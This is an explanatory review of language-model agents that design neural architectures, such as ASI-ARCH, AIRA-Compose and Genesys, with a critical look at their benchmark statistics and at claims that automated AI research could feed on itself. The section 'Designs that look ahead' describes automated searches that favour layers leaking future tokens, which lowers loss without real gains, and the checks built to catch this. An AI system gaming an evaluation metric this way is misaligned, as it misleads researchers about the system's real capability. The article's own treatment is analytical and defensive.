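In AIRA-Compose, language-model agents decide which arrangements of known components to try. In *Agentic Discovery of Neural Architectures*, Pepe, Lin and colleagues (2026) used 11 agents with a 24-hour budget. The agents tested candidates with millions of weights, and the best designs were then scaled up to 350 million, 1 billion and 3 billion weights. The search produced 14 architectures in two families. AIRAformers use the parts of a transformer, and AIRAhybrids combine those parts with Mamba. In a companion system, AIRA-Design, the agents wrote their own attention mechanisms.

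At 1 billion weights, AIRAformer-D beat Llama 3.2 by 2.4% on downstream tasks, and AIRAhybrid-D beat it by 3.8%. These are probably percentage points, as in *Composer*, which shares several authors. If the tests are comparable, AIRAformer-D is only slightly ahead of Composer's layouts, which beat Llama by about 2 points. Pepe and colleagues report that their architectures outperformed the ones Composer had found. AIRAhybrid-D, which had the larger gain, includes Mamba. Hand-designed Mamba hybrids had already beaten transformers in Liquid AI's tests, so it would be fairer to compare AIRAhybrid-D with another hybrid.

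"Llama 3.2" in these results almost certainly means the architecture retrained from scratch, not the model Meta released. Composer used the name this way and trained the architecture on the same number of tokens as the designs it was compared with. Meta trained the released model on trillions of tokens, so a design trained on a research budget would have little chance of beating it by changing the order of its layers. AIRA-Compose probably also used equal token budgets, but the headline percentages don't establish this.

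Pepe and colleagues also state that AIRAformer-C "scales 54% faster" than Llama 3.2. The claim refers to the scaling frontier, the curve through the best results at each training budget, rather than to the speed of training or text generation. It most naturally means that AIRAformer-C's curve is 54% steeper. In the formula error = a · c^(−k), where c is training compute, k would be 54% larger. If Llama's k were 0.05, ten times as much compute would reduce its error by 11%. AIRAformer-C's k would then be 0.077, and the same increase in compute would reduce its error by 16%.

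A difference like that would be very valuable if it held for larger models. But the models cover less than a tenfold range of sizes, and extrapolating to a model hundreds of times bigger turns a small error in the fitted slope into a large one. A design can also have a steep curve because it does badly at the smallest size.

Composer's advantage over Llama may not last at larger scales, although Acun and colleagues found it at every size they tested. AIRAformer-C scales 71% faster than Composer's best transformer but only 54% faster than Llama. If both percentages refer to the same kind of slope, Composer's design improves about 10% more slowly than Llama (1.54 / 1.71 ≈ 0.90), so its advantage would shrink with scale and eventually disappear.

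Also, design D has the best accuracy, but design C scales fastest. Luck probably inflates the best scores, because the search compared 14 architectures on more than one measure. If all 14 are equally good, the inflation is about 1.7 standard deviations on average.

It is also unclear how much the agents' judgement adds to an ordinary search. *Agentic Neural Architecture Search* (2026) tested this by separating the two. A language model designed a first architecture and divided it into slots with interchangeable parts, and a conventional search algorithm then chose the parts. Repeatedly asking the language model for designs brought quick improvement that soon levelled off, and the conventional search then improved the result further. All five language models tested could design a first architecture, but the weaker ones sometimes failed to construct a usable search space. This suggests that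 agents are good at setting up a search and finding a decent starting point, but older methods are still better at working through many combinations.

### How much attention the winners keep

None of these systems chose a layout without attention:

| System | Attention in the winning layout | Starting point | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| STAR, 1.1 billion weights | Cache worth about 2.6 ordinary blocks, against 24 in the transformer | Random weights | Research model, not released |
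| LFM2, smaller models | 6 of 16 blocks | Random weights | Released |
| Puzzle | Kept in some layers, reduced or removed in others | Trained Llama | Released as Nemotron models |
| Jet-Nemotron, 2 billion weights | 2 full and 2 sliding-window layers of 28 | Trained Qwen2.5 | Released |
| Composer | 9 of 27 or 10 of 29 layers | Random weights | Research models |
| AIRA-Compose | Some in both families | Random weights | Research models |

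STAR's result is probably the most informative, because its search space contained several substitutes for attention and its score rewarded a small cache. Even so, Acun and colleagues list self-attention among the components of its best model. In the runs that optimised only for quality, with no penalty for attention, evolution kept a lot of it even though the texts were only 4,096 tokens long. This fits the evidence from Arora and colleagues that recall affects perplexity even in everyday text.

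A good attention-free layout may still exist, since STAR tried only about 300 candidates and its first population already contained attention. Conversely, a search on short texts may keep too little attention for long ones. Acun and colleagues say they don't yet know how their layouts perform on long texts or complex reasoning, and that a search aimed at those abilities may need new proxy tasks.

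LFM2 and Nemotron brought rearranged layouts into real products, so this kind of search is already useful to companies that want cheaper models. Outside researchers have done little to test the claims that these searches beat human design. For example, Acun and colleagues couldn't retrain STAR's best model alongside their own because Liquid AI hadn't released it, so they copied its scores from Thomas and colleagues, who had trained it on different text.

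## Can language-model agents invent new components?

The searches described so far chose among parts that people had listed, but a language-model agent can write the code for a new layer itself. Since 2025 several groups have let agents do this, mostly for linear attention, and the agents have produced many working designs that beat human-made baselines in small models. Most of these designs recombine known ideas. The clearest case of a new component, from October 2026, is a modest addition to an existing memory rule.

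### How ASI-ARCH designs a layer

ASI-ARCH is the system with which Xu and colleagues claimed to have found 105 state-of-the-art architectures. They first released the paper in July 2025 and later revised it, and COLM 2026, a conference on language models, has reportedly accepted it. The search begins with DeltaNet, the linear attention layer with an error-correcting memory. Agents may rewrite the whole layer, as long as its inputs and outputs keep the same form and its computation grows more slowly than the square of the text's length. Each round has four steps:

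1. The Researcher agent receives one of the ten best designs so far, plus four examples from the next forty. It writes a new layer together with a short explanation. A language model compares the explanation with the five most similar earlier ones and rejects near-repeats, and another checks the code.
2. The Engineer trains a network with the new layer and tests it. If the code crashes, a debugging agent gets the error log and tries to repair it. A monitor stops any run that is more than twice as slow as the baseline.
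3. The Analyzer compares the result with those of closely related designs and writes down which change probably caused the difference.
4. A shared memory stores the design, the results and the analysis. It also holds about 150 summaries of ideas from some 100 human papers. The software looks up the three summaries that best match the weaknesses the Analyzer found, and the Researcher receives them in the next round.

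The agents in the original run were OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1, which are now well behind the best models. Their designs competed on this score:

fitness = ⅓ [σ(Δ_loss) + σ(Δ_benchmark) + judge]

Δ_loss and Δ_benchmark are the improvements over DeltaNet in training loss and average test score. The sigmoid function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) maps each to a value between 0 and 1. The last term is based on a language model's score for the design, from 1 to 10, which covers novelty, efficiency, complexity and elegance. The software converts a score s to (s − 1)/9.

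For example, suppose the two improvements, after scaling, are 1 and 2, and the judge's rating is 7. The terms are then 0.73, 0.88 and 0.67, and the fitness is 0.76. DeltaNet itself, with no improvement and a fixed rating of 5, would get 0.48. Because the sigmoid flattens out, raising the second improvement from 2 to 3 adds only 0.024 to the fitness, while one more point from the judge always adds 0.037. The judge's rating therefore counts for relatively more as the designs get better. Xu and colleagues intended this to stop the search from exploiting a single number, but it also means that selection late in the search depended partly on a language model's judgment of elegance.

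### From 1,773 designs to five

The search took about 20,000 GPU hours in total, half of them in the first stage:

| Stage | Weights | Training tokens | Designs tested | Designs that passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploration | 20 million | 1 billion | 1,773 | 1,350 |
| Verification | 340 million | 1 billion | about 150 | 105 |
| Final comparison | 1.3 billion | 15 billion | 5 | |

Three quarters of the designs passed the first filter, which required beating DeltaNet on both the measured scores and the judge's rating. This was an easy test, and each benchmark used only 500 questions at this stage, so chance moves a single score by about 2 points and an average of seven scores by about 0.8. At 20 million weights, many of the final 105 designs beat Gated DeltaNet, the stronger baseline, by less than 0.8 points, and a few did worse.

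Scores at the small size also predicted scores at the larger size rather poorly. HyenaMAFR, the highest-scoring design at 20 million weights, beat Gated DeltaNet by 4.1 points at that size but by only 1.3 at 340 million. The best design at 340 million beat Gated DeltaNet by 2.5 points, up from only 0.4 at 20 million.

"State of the art" refers to the second stage, in which all 105 designs had a lower loss than Gated DeltaNet and a higher average score on seven tests, by 0.3 to 2.5 points. The smallest margins are within sampling error, but most are well outside it. All the designs were compared with the same baseline, so if its training run turned out worse than usual, every margin is too large. The designs also represent fewer than 105 separate ideas. Fifteen have names that begin with "FusionGate", and Xu and colleagues note that some designs share a name and are similar.

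They also report that the number of state-of-the-art designs grew almost linearly as the search went on, and conclude that more compute reliably produces more discoveries. But a design only had to beat a fixed baseline to count. Once a search has found one family of layers that beats the baseline, variants of that family will keep beating it at a steady rate, whether or not the designs are still improving. Better evidence of progress is that losses and test scores in the pool of the 50 best designs kept improving late in the search.

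### What the best design computes

The best of the five finalists was FusionGatedFIRNet. The name refers to finite impulse response filters, which are convolutions with a filter of limited length. The layer sends its input along several parallel paths, some local and some global, one of them a delta-rule memory, and adds up the results:

output = Σᵢ gᵢ · pathᵢ(x)

Each gate gᵢ is a number that the layer computes from the current input. Other finalists set the gates with softmax, which forces them to sum to 1. FusionGatedFIRNet uses an independent sigmoid for each gate. If two paths both score 2, softmax gives each a weight of 0.5 and the sigmoid gives each 0.88. If the first score rises to 4, softmax cuts the second path to 0.12, while the sigmoid leaves it at 0.88. Local and global paths can therefore both stay fully active. The layer also learns, for each head, how long the delta-rule memory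 retains its contents.

An engineer could build most of this by connecting published blocks. The retention setting alters the delta rule, but it resembles the decay factor that Yang and colleagues had already added in Gated DeltaNet. By the test set out at the start, the layer is a rearrangement with perhaps a small invention. The other four finalists are also mostly new ways of dividing the input among known paths. One decides the split in two stages, and another gives each path a minimum share so that none goes unused.

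To measure originality, Xu and colleagues had a language model classify each design idea as coming from the human papers, the analysis of earlier experiments, or the agent's own invention.

| Source of the idea | All 1,773 designs | The 105 best |
|---|---|---|
| Human papers | 51.7% | 48.6% |
| Earlier experiments | 38.2% | 44.8% |
| Original | 10.1% | 6.6% |

Original ideas were rarer in the best designs than in the rest. The best designs used mainly gates and convolutions and rarely used exotic mechanisms, even though the agents had instructions to try ideas from thermodynamics, quantum theory or neuroscience when they started repeating themselves. The percentages would be easier to interpret alongside the same analysis of human designs. A large share of the ideas in Gated DeltaNet or Mamba-2 would surely also turn out to come from earlier papers.

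### How much better are the finalists?

The headline result is that the best design improved on DeltaNet by 0.97 points, nearly three times the 0.34 points by which Mamba-2 did. All the models had 1.3 billion weights and the same 15 billion tokens of training text:

| Model | 8 tests used in the search | 6 new tests | All 14 | Perplexity (WikiText) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeltaNet | 55.76 | 44.74 | 51.04 | 17.00 |
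| Gated DeltaNet | 55.09 | 44.28 | 50.46 | 16.84 |
| Mamba-2 | 56.47 | 44.61 | 51.38 | 16.66 |
| FusionGatedFIRNet | 57.28 | 44.99 | 52.01 | 15.77 |
| Mean of the five finalists | 56.53 | 45.03 | 51.60 | 16.18 |

The five finalists gained 0.56 points on average, and one gained only 0.07. Their average gain was 0.77 points on the tests that had guided the search but 0.29 on new ones. FusionGatedFIRNet's gain fell more sharply, from 1.52 to 0.25. Drops this large suggest that part of the original gain was overfitting or luck, though Xu and colleagues take the gain on new tests as confirmation that the designs had not merely overfitted.

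Gated DeltaNet scored below DeltaNet here, although Yang and colleagues had found it clearly better. Two tests account for the whole deficit. One is BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions on which a model can score about 62% by always answering yes. Gated DeltaNet scored 54% and DeltaNet 61%, so neither score is much evidence of ability. The other is QA4MRE, which has only 120 questions, so Gated DeltaNet's 5-point deficit there amounts to six questions.

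On a test with n questions and a true accuracy p, the measured accuracy has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). That comes to about 4.5 points for QA4MRE and between 0.2 and 1.6 points for the other tests, given their usual sizes. The average of all 14 then has a standard error of about 0.4 points, and QA4MRE contributes more than half of its variance. The difference between two models' averages has a standard error of 0.6 points if their errors are independent and perhaps 0.4 if they tend to fail on the same questions. Mamba-2's difference of 0.34 points is therefore indistinguishable from zero, and a ratio with that difference as its denominator means very little.

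The gain of 0.97 points is only about two standard errors, and it is for the best of five designs. Leaving out QA4MRE strengthens the case, raising FusionGatedFIRNet's lead over DeltaNet to 1.18 points, or about three standard errors, and the finalists' mean gain on the new tests from 0.29 to 0.61. FusionGatedFIRNet's perplexity is also 7% lower than DeltaNet's. It is therefore probably better than DeltaNet after the same number of tokens, though ruling out luck would require repeating the training from new starting weights.

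The finalists trained on the same number of tokens as DeltaNet but used more compute. They train 18 to 32% more slowly, so they took 1.2 to 1.5 times as long. They also need 1.4 to 2 times the memory and process a prompt at little more than half DeltaNet's speed, which is about as fast as Mamba-2. Xu and colleagues describe this as competitive. Given the same training time, DeltaNet could have trained on several billion more tokens and closed part of the gap.

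The comparison also lacks a model with full attention, so it provides no evidence about replacing the transformer. The search could not have selected for recall, the main weakness of linear attention. At 20 million weights, both baselines scored 0% on FDA, the document extraction test, and under 1% on two similar tests, so better recall in a candidate would hardly have shown in its scores.

Some other checks are more encouraging. Xu and colleagues ran a shortened search twice with another language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and the fitness of the best design rose in almost the same way both times. With the same model and 120 attempts, ASI-ARCH produced valid designs 37% of the time, compared with 8% for OpenEvolve, a general-purpose evolution system.

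The system also summarised its findings as design rules and applied them to three other linear architectures. Mamba-2 gained 0.35 points and HGRN2, a recurrent design, gained 0.14. GLA gained 2.05 points, but it had the lowest initial score of the three and still ended slightly below the unmodified Mamba-2.

### Designs that look ahead

If a new layer lets information about later tokens reach an earlier position, the model can copy the token it is meant to predict, which lowers its training loss without making it more capable. Such leaks are easy to introduce by accident. A convolution leaks if its filter is centred on the current token instead of ending there, and so does a layer that rescales each vector by an average over the whole text. Automated search increases the risk because it favours designs with low loss, and a leak is the easiest way to lower the loss.

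ASI-ARCH has several guards against this. Before training, a language model checks the code for masks that fail to hide later tokens or are applied after softmax instead of before it. During training, the monitor stops runs with an abnormally low loss. Afterwards, the software discards any design with a loss more than 10% below the baseline's, on the assumption that no legitimate design improves that much.

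The 10% limit catches only large leaks. DeltaNet's final loss at 20 million weights was 4.57, so the limit was about 4.12. The lowest loss among the 105 designs at that size was 4.31, about 6% below DeltaNet's. A small leak could produce a gain of that size.

The final check is much stronger. The software changes some later tokens and checks that the network's internal values at earlier positions stay exactly the same. If they change, the layer leaks, even if the code looks correct. The test can still miss a leak that appears only under conditions it doesn't try, such as a particular text length. ASI-ARCH applied the test at 340 million weights, so a leaky design could have passed the first stage's code inspection and served as a parent for others. The test should still have caught that design's own leak before it reached the list of 105.

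Benchmarks also give some protection against designs that let a model look ahead at the tokens it is supposed to predict. In a multiple-choice test, the software usually compares the probabilities the model assigns to each answer. A model that can look ahead assigns a high probability to every answer, so its accuracy doesn't improve. A design whose loss improves a lot while its benchmark scores stay flat is therefore suspect.

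### Searches beyond linear attention

ASI-ARCH had ruled out full attention in advance. Genesys, which Cheng, Clark and Richardson built at the Allen Institute for AI, gave its agents more freedom. It accepts any block that turns a list of token vectors into another list of the same shape without using later tokens to compute earlier outputs, so it can produce transformers, state space models or something else. They presented it in *Language Modeling by Language Models* at the NeurIPS conference in 2025.

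Genesys represents a block as a tree of smaller units, such as an attention unit inside a transformer block. A designer agent chooses an earlier design, reads related work in a library of 297 papers, and rewrites one unit. Other agents criticise the proposal before anyone uses compute to test it. A checker then reads and runs the code to test whether it is causal, numerically stable and reasonably efficient. Working on one unit at a time raised the share of usable designs by about 86 percentage points compared with asking a language model for a whole block at once, so asking for a whole block can have worked at most about 14% of the time.

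The system tests many designs at 14 million weights and progressively fewer at larger sizes, up to 350 million. It trained and tested 1,062 of its 1,162 new designs. The best ones beat comparable models, including a GPT-2-style transformer and Mamba-2, on six of nine common benchmarks. This comparison is more relevant than ASI-ARCH's because it includes a transformer, but six out of nine is a thin margin. If a new design were only as good as a single rival and the nine tests were independent, it would still win at least six of them about a quarter of the time, so with more than a thousand designs to choose from, some would do so by luck.

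In AIRA-Design, the companion to AIRA-Compose, Pepe and colleagues asked 20 agents to write attention mechanisms for Long Range Arena, a set of tests on long inputs. The best designs fell short of the human record but came within 2.3% of it at matching documents and within 2.6% at classifying texts. The results are also limited because models for these tests learn one narrow task instead of general language.

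The agents did beat the published record in another test, Autoresearch, which builds on a framework by Andrej Karpathy. An agent edits the training script of a small language model, trains the model for a fixed time (five minutes in the original setup), and tries to lower the model's error on new text. The error is measured in bits per byte, the average number of bits the model would need to encode each byte of the text. An agent running Claude Opus 4.5 reached 0.968.

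The agent can change anything in the script, including the learning rate, so this record might not reflect any improvement in architecture. In *What an Autonomous Agent Discovers About Molecular Transformer Design*, Wijaya (2026) ran 3,106 experiments of the same kind, on models with about 8.6 million weights, to separate the effect of architecture from that of training settings. In some runs the agent could change everything, and in others it could change only training settings such as the learning rate and batch size. On English text, the starting model scored 1.153 bits per byte. Tuning only the settings lowered that to 1.147 on average, and letting the agent change everything lowered it to 1.123, so Wijaya attributes 81% of the improvement to architecture.

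The result was the opposite for SMILES, a notation for writing molecules as short strings of characters. The agent did better there when it could change only the settings, presumably because it wasted fewer of its roughly 100 attempts on architecture.

Five minutes of training was also a mediocre proxy for longer training. Wijaya ranked 20 architectures for molecules after five minutes and after two hours of training, and the two rankings had a correlation of only 0.54. The shorter training is enough to spot a large improvement but not to choose between good designs.

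### Do agents repeat familiar patterns?

Yoshimura, Sun and colleagues (2026) argue in *LLM as a Tool, Not an Agent* that language models keep proposing a narrow set of designs found in their training data. Their software therefore takes most decisions away from the language model. It collects modules from existing source code and represents each architecture as a tree of these modules. An algorithm designed to favor variety picks the type of change and often the place to make it, and the language model fills in only the remaining details.

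This approach beat earlier search methods on three small image benchmarks, by 0.69, 1.83 and 2.68 percentage points. Yoshimura and colleagues also found that relying less on the language model could produce better architectures. These results are reasonable evidence that an agent's habitual choices can limit a search. They are weaker evidence that agents can invent components, because the software only combines existing modules. It finds less obvious combinations but doesn't change the equations inside the modules.

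Wijaya's experiments support the complaint more directly. Two of the agent's most useful changes to the small models were sharing keys and values between heads and adding a gate to the feed-forward block. Both were standard long before and are used in Llama 3. The starting model had neither, so some of the 81% that he credits to architecture came from adding familiar parts. It already had squared ReLU, the function that Primer's search selected in 2021.

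Wijaya draws a different conclusion from the repetition. The agent arrived at somewhat different architectures for English, proteins and molecules, yet all 41 of its changes worked about equally well in all three. He takes this as a sign that good transformer changes are general, and that the architectures differed because of the order in which the agent happened to try things. On this view, the agent found the familiar changes because they work. But it may have remembered them instead, and the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations because the agent would produce the same changes either way.

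The workflow may limit these agents as much as the language model does. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (Safdar and Saadeldin, 2026) followed one agent through about 100 experiments over ten weeks. The agent had to improve an unusual image model in which attention compares channels of the image instead of positions, so most standard tricks did not apply. One early idea produced about 80% of the total gain on CIFAR-10, a small image benchmark, and dozens of later attempts added little.

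Safdar and Saadeldin attribute most of the agent's caution to the rule that, after each experiment, it kept the change if the score improved and otherwise reverted it. Under this rule, which Autoresearch also uses, an idea can never succeed if it needs two steps and the first worsens the score. They attribute the rest of the caution to the agent avoiding risk after bold changes failed and relying on papers it knew.

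Progress resumed when the researchers gave the agent access to the literature, although they changed other things at the same time. Later they asked for bolder ideas and listed five example directions. The agent tried adaptations of all five, which is hard to call independent invention. But it also overturned a standard design choice in this unfamiliar setting, which is some evidence that it could follow its results even when they conflicted with what it knew. All of this comes from one run of one agent.

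*From Memorization to Creativity* (Khalid, Ignatov and Timofte, 2026) provides evidence that a language model can design image networks with varied layouts, but not that it can invent new components. The study repeatedly trained the model on its own successful designs. Although this might be expected to make the model repeat itself, over 22 cycles it produced 455 architectures that passed a novelty filter. The filter compared code and rejected a design only if its similarity to an earlier one exceeded about 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1, so two networks with the same operations in a different order could easily pass. The prompt also allowed only standard operations.

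*EvoTreeNAD* (Yu, Jiu and colleagues, 2026) starts its search with no initial architecture and no list of parts. The system keeps a family tree of every design and develops the branches whose best descendants have done well, so it can keep building on a design that is weak itself. In a controlled test, this worked better than always continuing from the best new design, which is consistent with the criticism of greedy rules. Its architectures misclassified 2.05% of the images in CIFAR-10, a lower rate than the earlier methods it was compared with. Starting without an architecture removes one source of human bias, but the language model's designs are still influenced by what its training data contained about image networks.

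Xu and colleagues accept that their agents mostly reuse known ideas and consider this a strength, arguing that people in specialised fields also make reliable progress by building on proven techniques. That is a fair answer if the goal is a better linear attention layer. But the system's best designs contain fewer original ideas than its average ones, so it doesn't look close to inventing something as different from attention as attention was from recurrence.

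### A component from a team of agents

The newest result is from *Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures* (October 2026), which starts from the problem of repetition. The researchers gave each of 16 agents, all running GPT-6 Astra, the background of a different discipline. An agent with a background in Bayesian filtering, for example, focuses on how surprising an error is given the uncertainty, while one with a background in streaming algorithms focuses on which questions a summary of limited size must be able to answer. Each agent keeps private notes, and all can read a shared record of results.

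The search ran for 80 rounds, with one agent proposing a design in each. After every agent had taken one turn, the software chose the next agent by a score with two parts. The first was the agent's average past contribution, with recent results weighted more heavily. The second was a bonus proportional to 1/√N, where N is roughly the number of turns the agent had taken. An agent with a quarter as many turns as another got twice the bonus, which kept an agent that succeeded early from getting all the later turns.

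The agents tried to improve Gated DeltaNet-2 (GDN2), a successor to Gated DeltaNet that controls erasing and writing separately. Their score was the average improvement across prediction, common-sense questions and retrieval, so it included a direct test of recall, which ASI-ARCH's score did not.

The best design, Context-First DeltaNet, adds a second memory to the layer. In GDN2, as in its predecessors, a token reads Sq from the matrix memory S, and the result is close to zero if the query q matches nothing stored there. The new layer also carries a vector z, which it updates as the text comes in, and its output combines the two:

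output = (contribution from z) + Sq

The first part doesn't depend on the query, so every token receives some general context along with whatever its query retrieves. Recurrent networks have long used a running vector, but the combination changes how the layer reads its memory. The combination therefore counts as an invention by the test used here, provided no earlier design reads its memory the same way.

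This experiment also met more of the conditions for a fair test than ASI-ARCH did. The researchers matched total computation, so a design that needed more computation per token trained on fewer tokens. They used the same optimiser settings for every model and rejected any design that took 1.2 times as long per training step as GDN2. They searched at 150 million weights, then trained the winner from scratch at 1.3 billion, using as much computation as Gated DeltaNet needs for 100 billion tokens. The winner beat GDN2 in every category, including retrieval from real documents. They compared it only with other linear attention designs, so it is still unknown how the new layer would compare with a transformer or work in a hybrid.

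The researchers also repeated the search with parts of the set-up removed. Without the different backgrounds, the search stopped improving early, even though the language model was the same. Without private notes, or with turns shared equally, the agents found weaker designs. Changing the instructions and workflow can therefore reduce at least some of the repetition that Yoshimura and colleagues complain of. When the score counted only how well each design predicted text, improvements carried over less reliably to the other tests.

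## How much could machine-found architectures speed up AI progress?

The 16 agents that designed Context-First DeltaNet all ran on GPT-6 Astra, so a current language model has already helped to design a component that its successors could use. If components like this made models cheaper to train, progress could feed on itself:

1. A better architecture needs less computation to reach a given level of ability.
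2. A company with a fixed computing budget can therefore train a more capable model.
3. The more capable model is a better research agent, so it finds the next architecture sooner.

The history of the transformer suggests that a new architecture can make training hundreds of times cheaper. Those found by machines so far save far less, and there is little evidence yet that better agents would find much better ones. Machine-found architectures therefore probably add little to the pace of AI progress today.

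A broader form of the argument appears in GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, a September 2026 paper by the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark and others. They point out that only thousands of people now work on the most advanced AI. Because software can run in many copies, automating this work could add the equivalent of millions more researchers, and years of progress might then take months. The argument covers all AI research, of which architecture could be a small part.

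### How much past progress came from architecture?

An earlier estimate held that the computation language models needed to reach a given quality fell 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find the source of this efficiency gain by training small models with and without various improvements. Most of the changes they tested gave less than a twofold gain.

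The move from the LSTM to the transformer was different, because its benefit grew with scale. To reach a fairly high loss, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as a modern transformer, and to reach a lower loss it needed 29 times as much. Gundlach and colleagues put the gap at about 77 times for the computing budgets of 2017. For those of 2023, they estimate that even an early transformer would have had a 352-fold advantage. Their full account for 2023 is:

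| Change | Gain in efficiency | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to early transformer | 352 times | 72% |
| Better balance between model size and amount of text | 3.7 times | 16% |
| Other changes, including mixture of experts | 2.6 times | 12% |
| All together | about 3,360 times | 100% |

The shares are shares of the logarithm, because the gains multiply.

The gap widens because the transformer's error falls faster as computation increases. In the formula error = a · c^(−k), where c is computation, the transformer has a larger k than the LSTM. Suppose k is 0.09 for the transformer, close to the 0.093 that Gundlach and colleagues measured, and 0.06 for the LSTM. Halving the error then takes about 2,200 times as much computation for the transformer and 104,000 times as much for the LSTM, so the transformer's advantage grows 47-fold. The improvements to the transformer since 2017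 hardly changed k. They saved roughly the same proportion of computation at every size tested.

The 352-fold figure extrapolates far beyond the experiments. The largest transformer tested had 29 million weights. If it trained on 20 tokens per weight, a common rule, it used about 10¹⁷ operations, while the 2023 budget was 1.3 × 10²². A small error in either k would change the result a lot, and Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that more careful tuning might have improved the LSTM's k. But when they made the difference in k 25% larger or smaller, the transformer and the better balance of model size and training text still accounted for most of the explained gain. They did no experiments on training data, which some researchers consider the main source of progress.

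These results also show that measured algorithmic progress depends on the baseline. A series of ever larger mixture-of-experts transformers gains about 63% in efficiency every year when compared with an LSTM, but it is always about twice as efficient as an ordinary transformer, so it shows no progress by that measure. Some of the improvement credited to new ideas since 2017 may therefore have come from larger budgets, which increased the transformer's advantage over the LSTM. ASI-ARCH's near-linear count of discoveries is open to a similar objection because it also used a fixed baseline.

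A machine-found architecture would have to improve k to have an effect like the transformer's. Pepe and colleagues claim that AIRAformer-C scales 54% faster than Llama 3.2. If that figure refers to k, it would imply a difference about as large as the one in this example, but the claim is based on models of at most 3 billion weights.

### Six gains of 20%

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) assumes in its economic model of AI research that efficiency triples every year. That equals about six successive 20% gains (1.2⁶ ≈ 2.99), so architecture search would have to find a 20% gain every two months just to match the present pace. The paper also cites an estimate of tenfold progress a year when everything besides basic training is included, which would equal nearly 13 such gains.

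The gains would also have to be compatible. When Gundlach and colleagues multiplied the separate benefits of their changes, they got a factor of 21.7, but a model with all the changes was only 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM. If six gains of 20% overlapped to the same degree, they would improve efficiency by a factor of about 2.1 instead of 3.

Primer at best halved the computation that an already improved transformer needed. If better algorithms cut the computation needed to a third each year, that equals between seven and eight months of progress. The gain would be valuable if it held in today's largest models, but it would happen only once. To raise the pace permanently, searches would have to keep producing such gains beyond what researchers would have found anyway.

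### AlphaEvolve speeds up Gemini

Google has used machine-found improvements, though not new architectures, in training its main models. Its AlphaEvolve system improves computer programs. As Scientific American's *New Google AI Chatbot Tackles Complex Math and Science* explains, a user supplies a problem, a first solution and a way to score solutions. A Gemini model proposes hundreds or thousands of modifications, another program scores them, and Gemini develops the best ones further.

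One of AlphaEvolve's targets was a matrix multiplication kernel, a low-level program that carries out that single operation on the chip. Google DeepMind (2025) reports that AlphaEvolve found a better way to split large multiplications into smaller ones, which made the kernel 23% faster and cut Gemini's training time by 1%.

These figures imply that the kernel took up about 5% of the training time, so even an infinitely fast version would have saved no more than that. It would take about 18 savings of 1% to match a 20% gain, and about 109 to match a year of threefold progress. The result shows an AI system speeding up the training of its own successors, but the architecture stayed the same because the new kernel performs the same multiplication as the old one.

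This also makes a kernel much easier to improve automatically than an architecture. An engineer can check in minutes that a new kernel gives the right answers and then time it, but testing a new architecture requires a training run. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where checking takes few resources, and they name architecture as a case where it takes many. They add that progress limited to the easy parts tends to come in spurts. If two processes each take half the computation, eliminating the computation for one only doubles overall efficiency, and any further gain has to come from the other.

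Even on tasks that are easy to check, agents may soon stop finding improvements. Cunningham and colleagues describe an experiment by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, in which an agent tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. People working on this problem need roughly $2,500 of labour for each 1% speedup. The agent found its early improvements cheaply, but its progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending. This result comes from a single run, so it is only weak evidence about agents in general.

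### What the laboratories report

Anthropic and OpenAI have both published figures on the share of their research that AI now does. According to GovAI, Anthropic reported that in August 2026 its systems completed 26% of its AI research and development with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier.

OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had built an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, OpenAI's agents were doing 3.1 eight-hour workdays for each workday of human labour. But people had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

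Neither company says how much of this work concerned architecture. OpenAI sorted its agents' output by activity (deciding, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating) rather than by the part of the model that the work improved. Writing a new attention layer and repairing a data pipeline would both count as building. High-level planning, which would include the decision to pursue a new architecture, was still a minimal share of the output.

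The figures also measure activity better than progress. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic now that Claude writes so much code. OpenAI likewise expects computing power and the tasks that are hardest to automate to become the bottlenecks. Anthropic believes that AI has made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), a secondhand account of the company's August risk report.

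Companies that specifically try to improve architectures may provide clearer evidence about them. Discovery Loop, a company with backing and computing power from Google, plans to use its automated research system first to improve its own architectures, according to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026).

### Is the loop strong enough to sustain itself?

A feedback loop can speed progress up without making it accelerate indefinitely. What matters is whether each round of improvement leads to another that is at least as large. Cunningham and colleagues express this as a product of three quantities:

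return to research × research gained per point of capability × points gained from efficiency > 1

They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. They set the return to research at 1 because efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. Judging by past models, multiplying efficiency by e (about 2.7) adds 6.5 points. The loop therefore sustains itself only if each extra point makes research at least 1/6.5, or about 15%, more productive. An architecture with 20% better efficiency would add about 1.2 points, slightly more than the difference between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8.

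They estimate the actual gain at 9% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose benefit to engineers was unclear when it came out in early 2025. Anthropic's staff have since estimated that AI makes them about four times as productive, which is equivalent to a 9% gain for each of the 16 points (1.09¹⁶ ≈ 4). Reaching the threshold would have required a more than ninefold improvement. Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold estimate is very likely too high. If AI has less than doubled productivity, as Benzinga's account suggests, the gain is less than 4.5% per point.

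Suppose a company permanently increases its research effort by 10%. In this model, efficiency eventually rises 10% above what it would have been. The resulting better models add 5.5% to research effort, which raises efficiency by another 5.5%, then 3%, and so on, for a total of about 24%. AI more than doubles the effect of the extra effort. Each round of gains is smaller than the last, though the rounds would stop shrinking at 15% per point.

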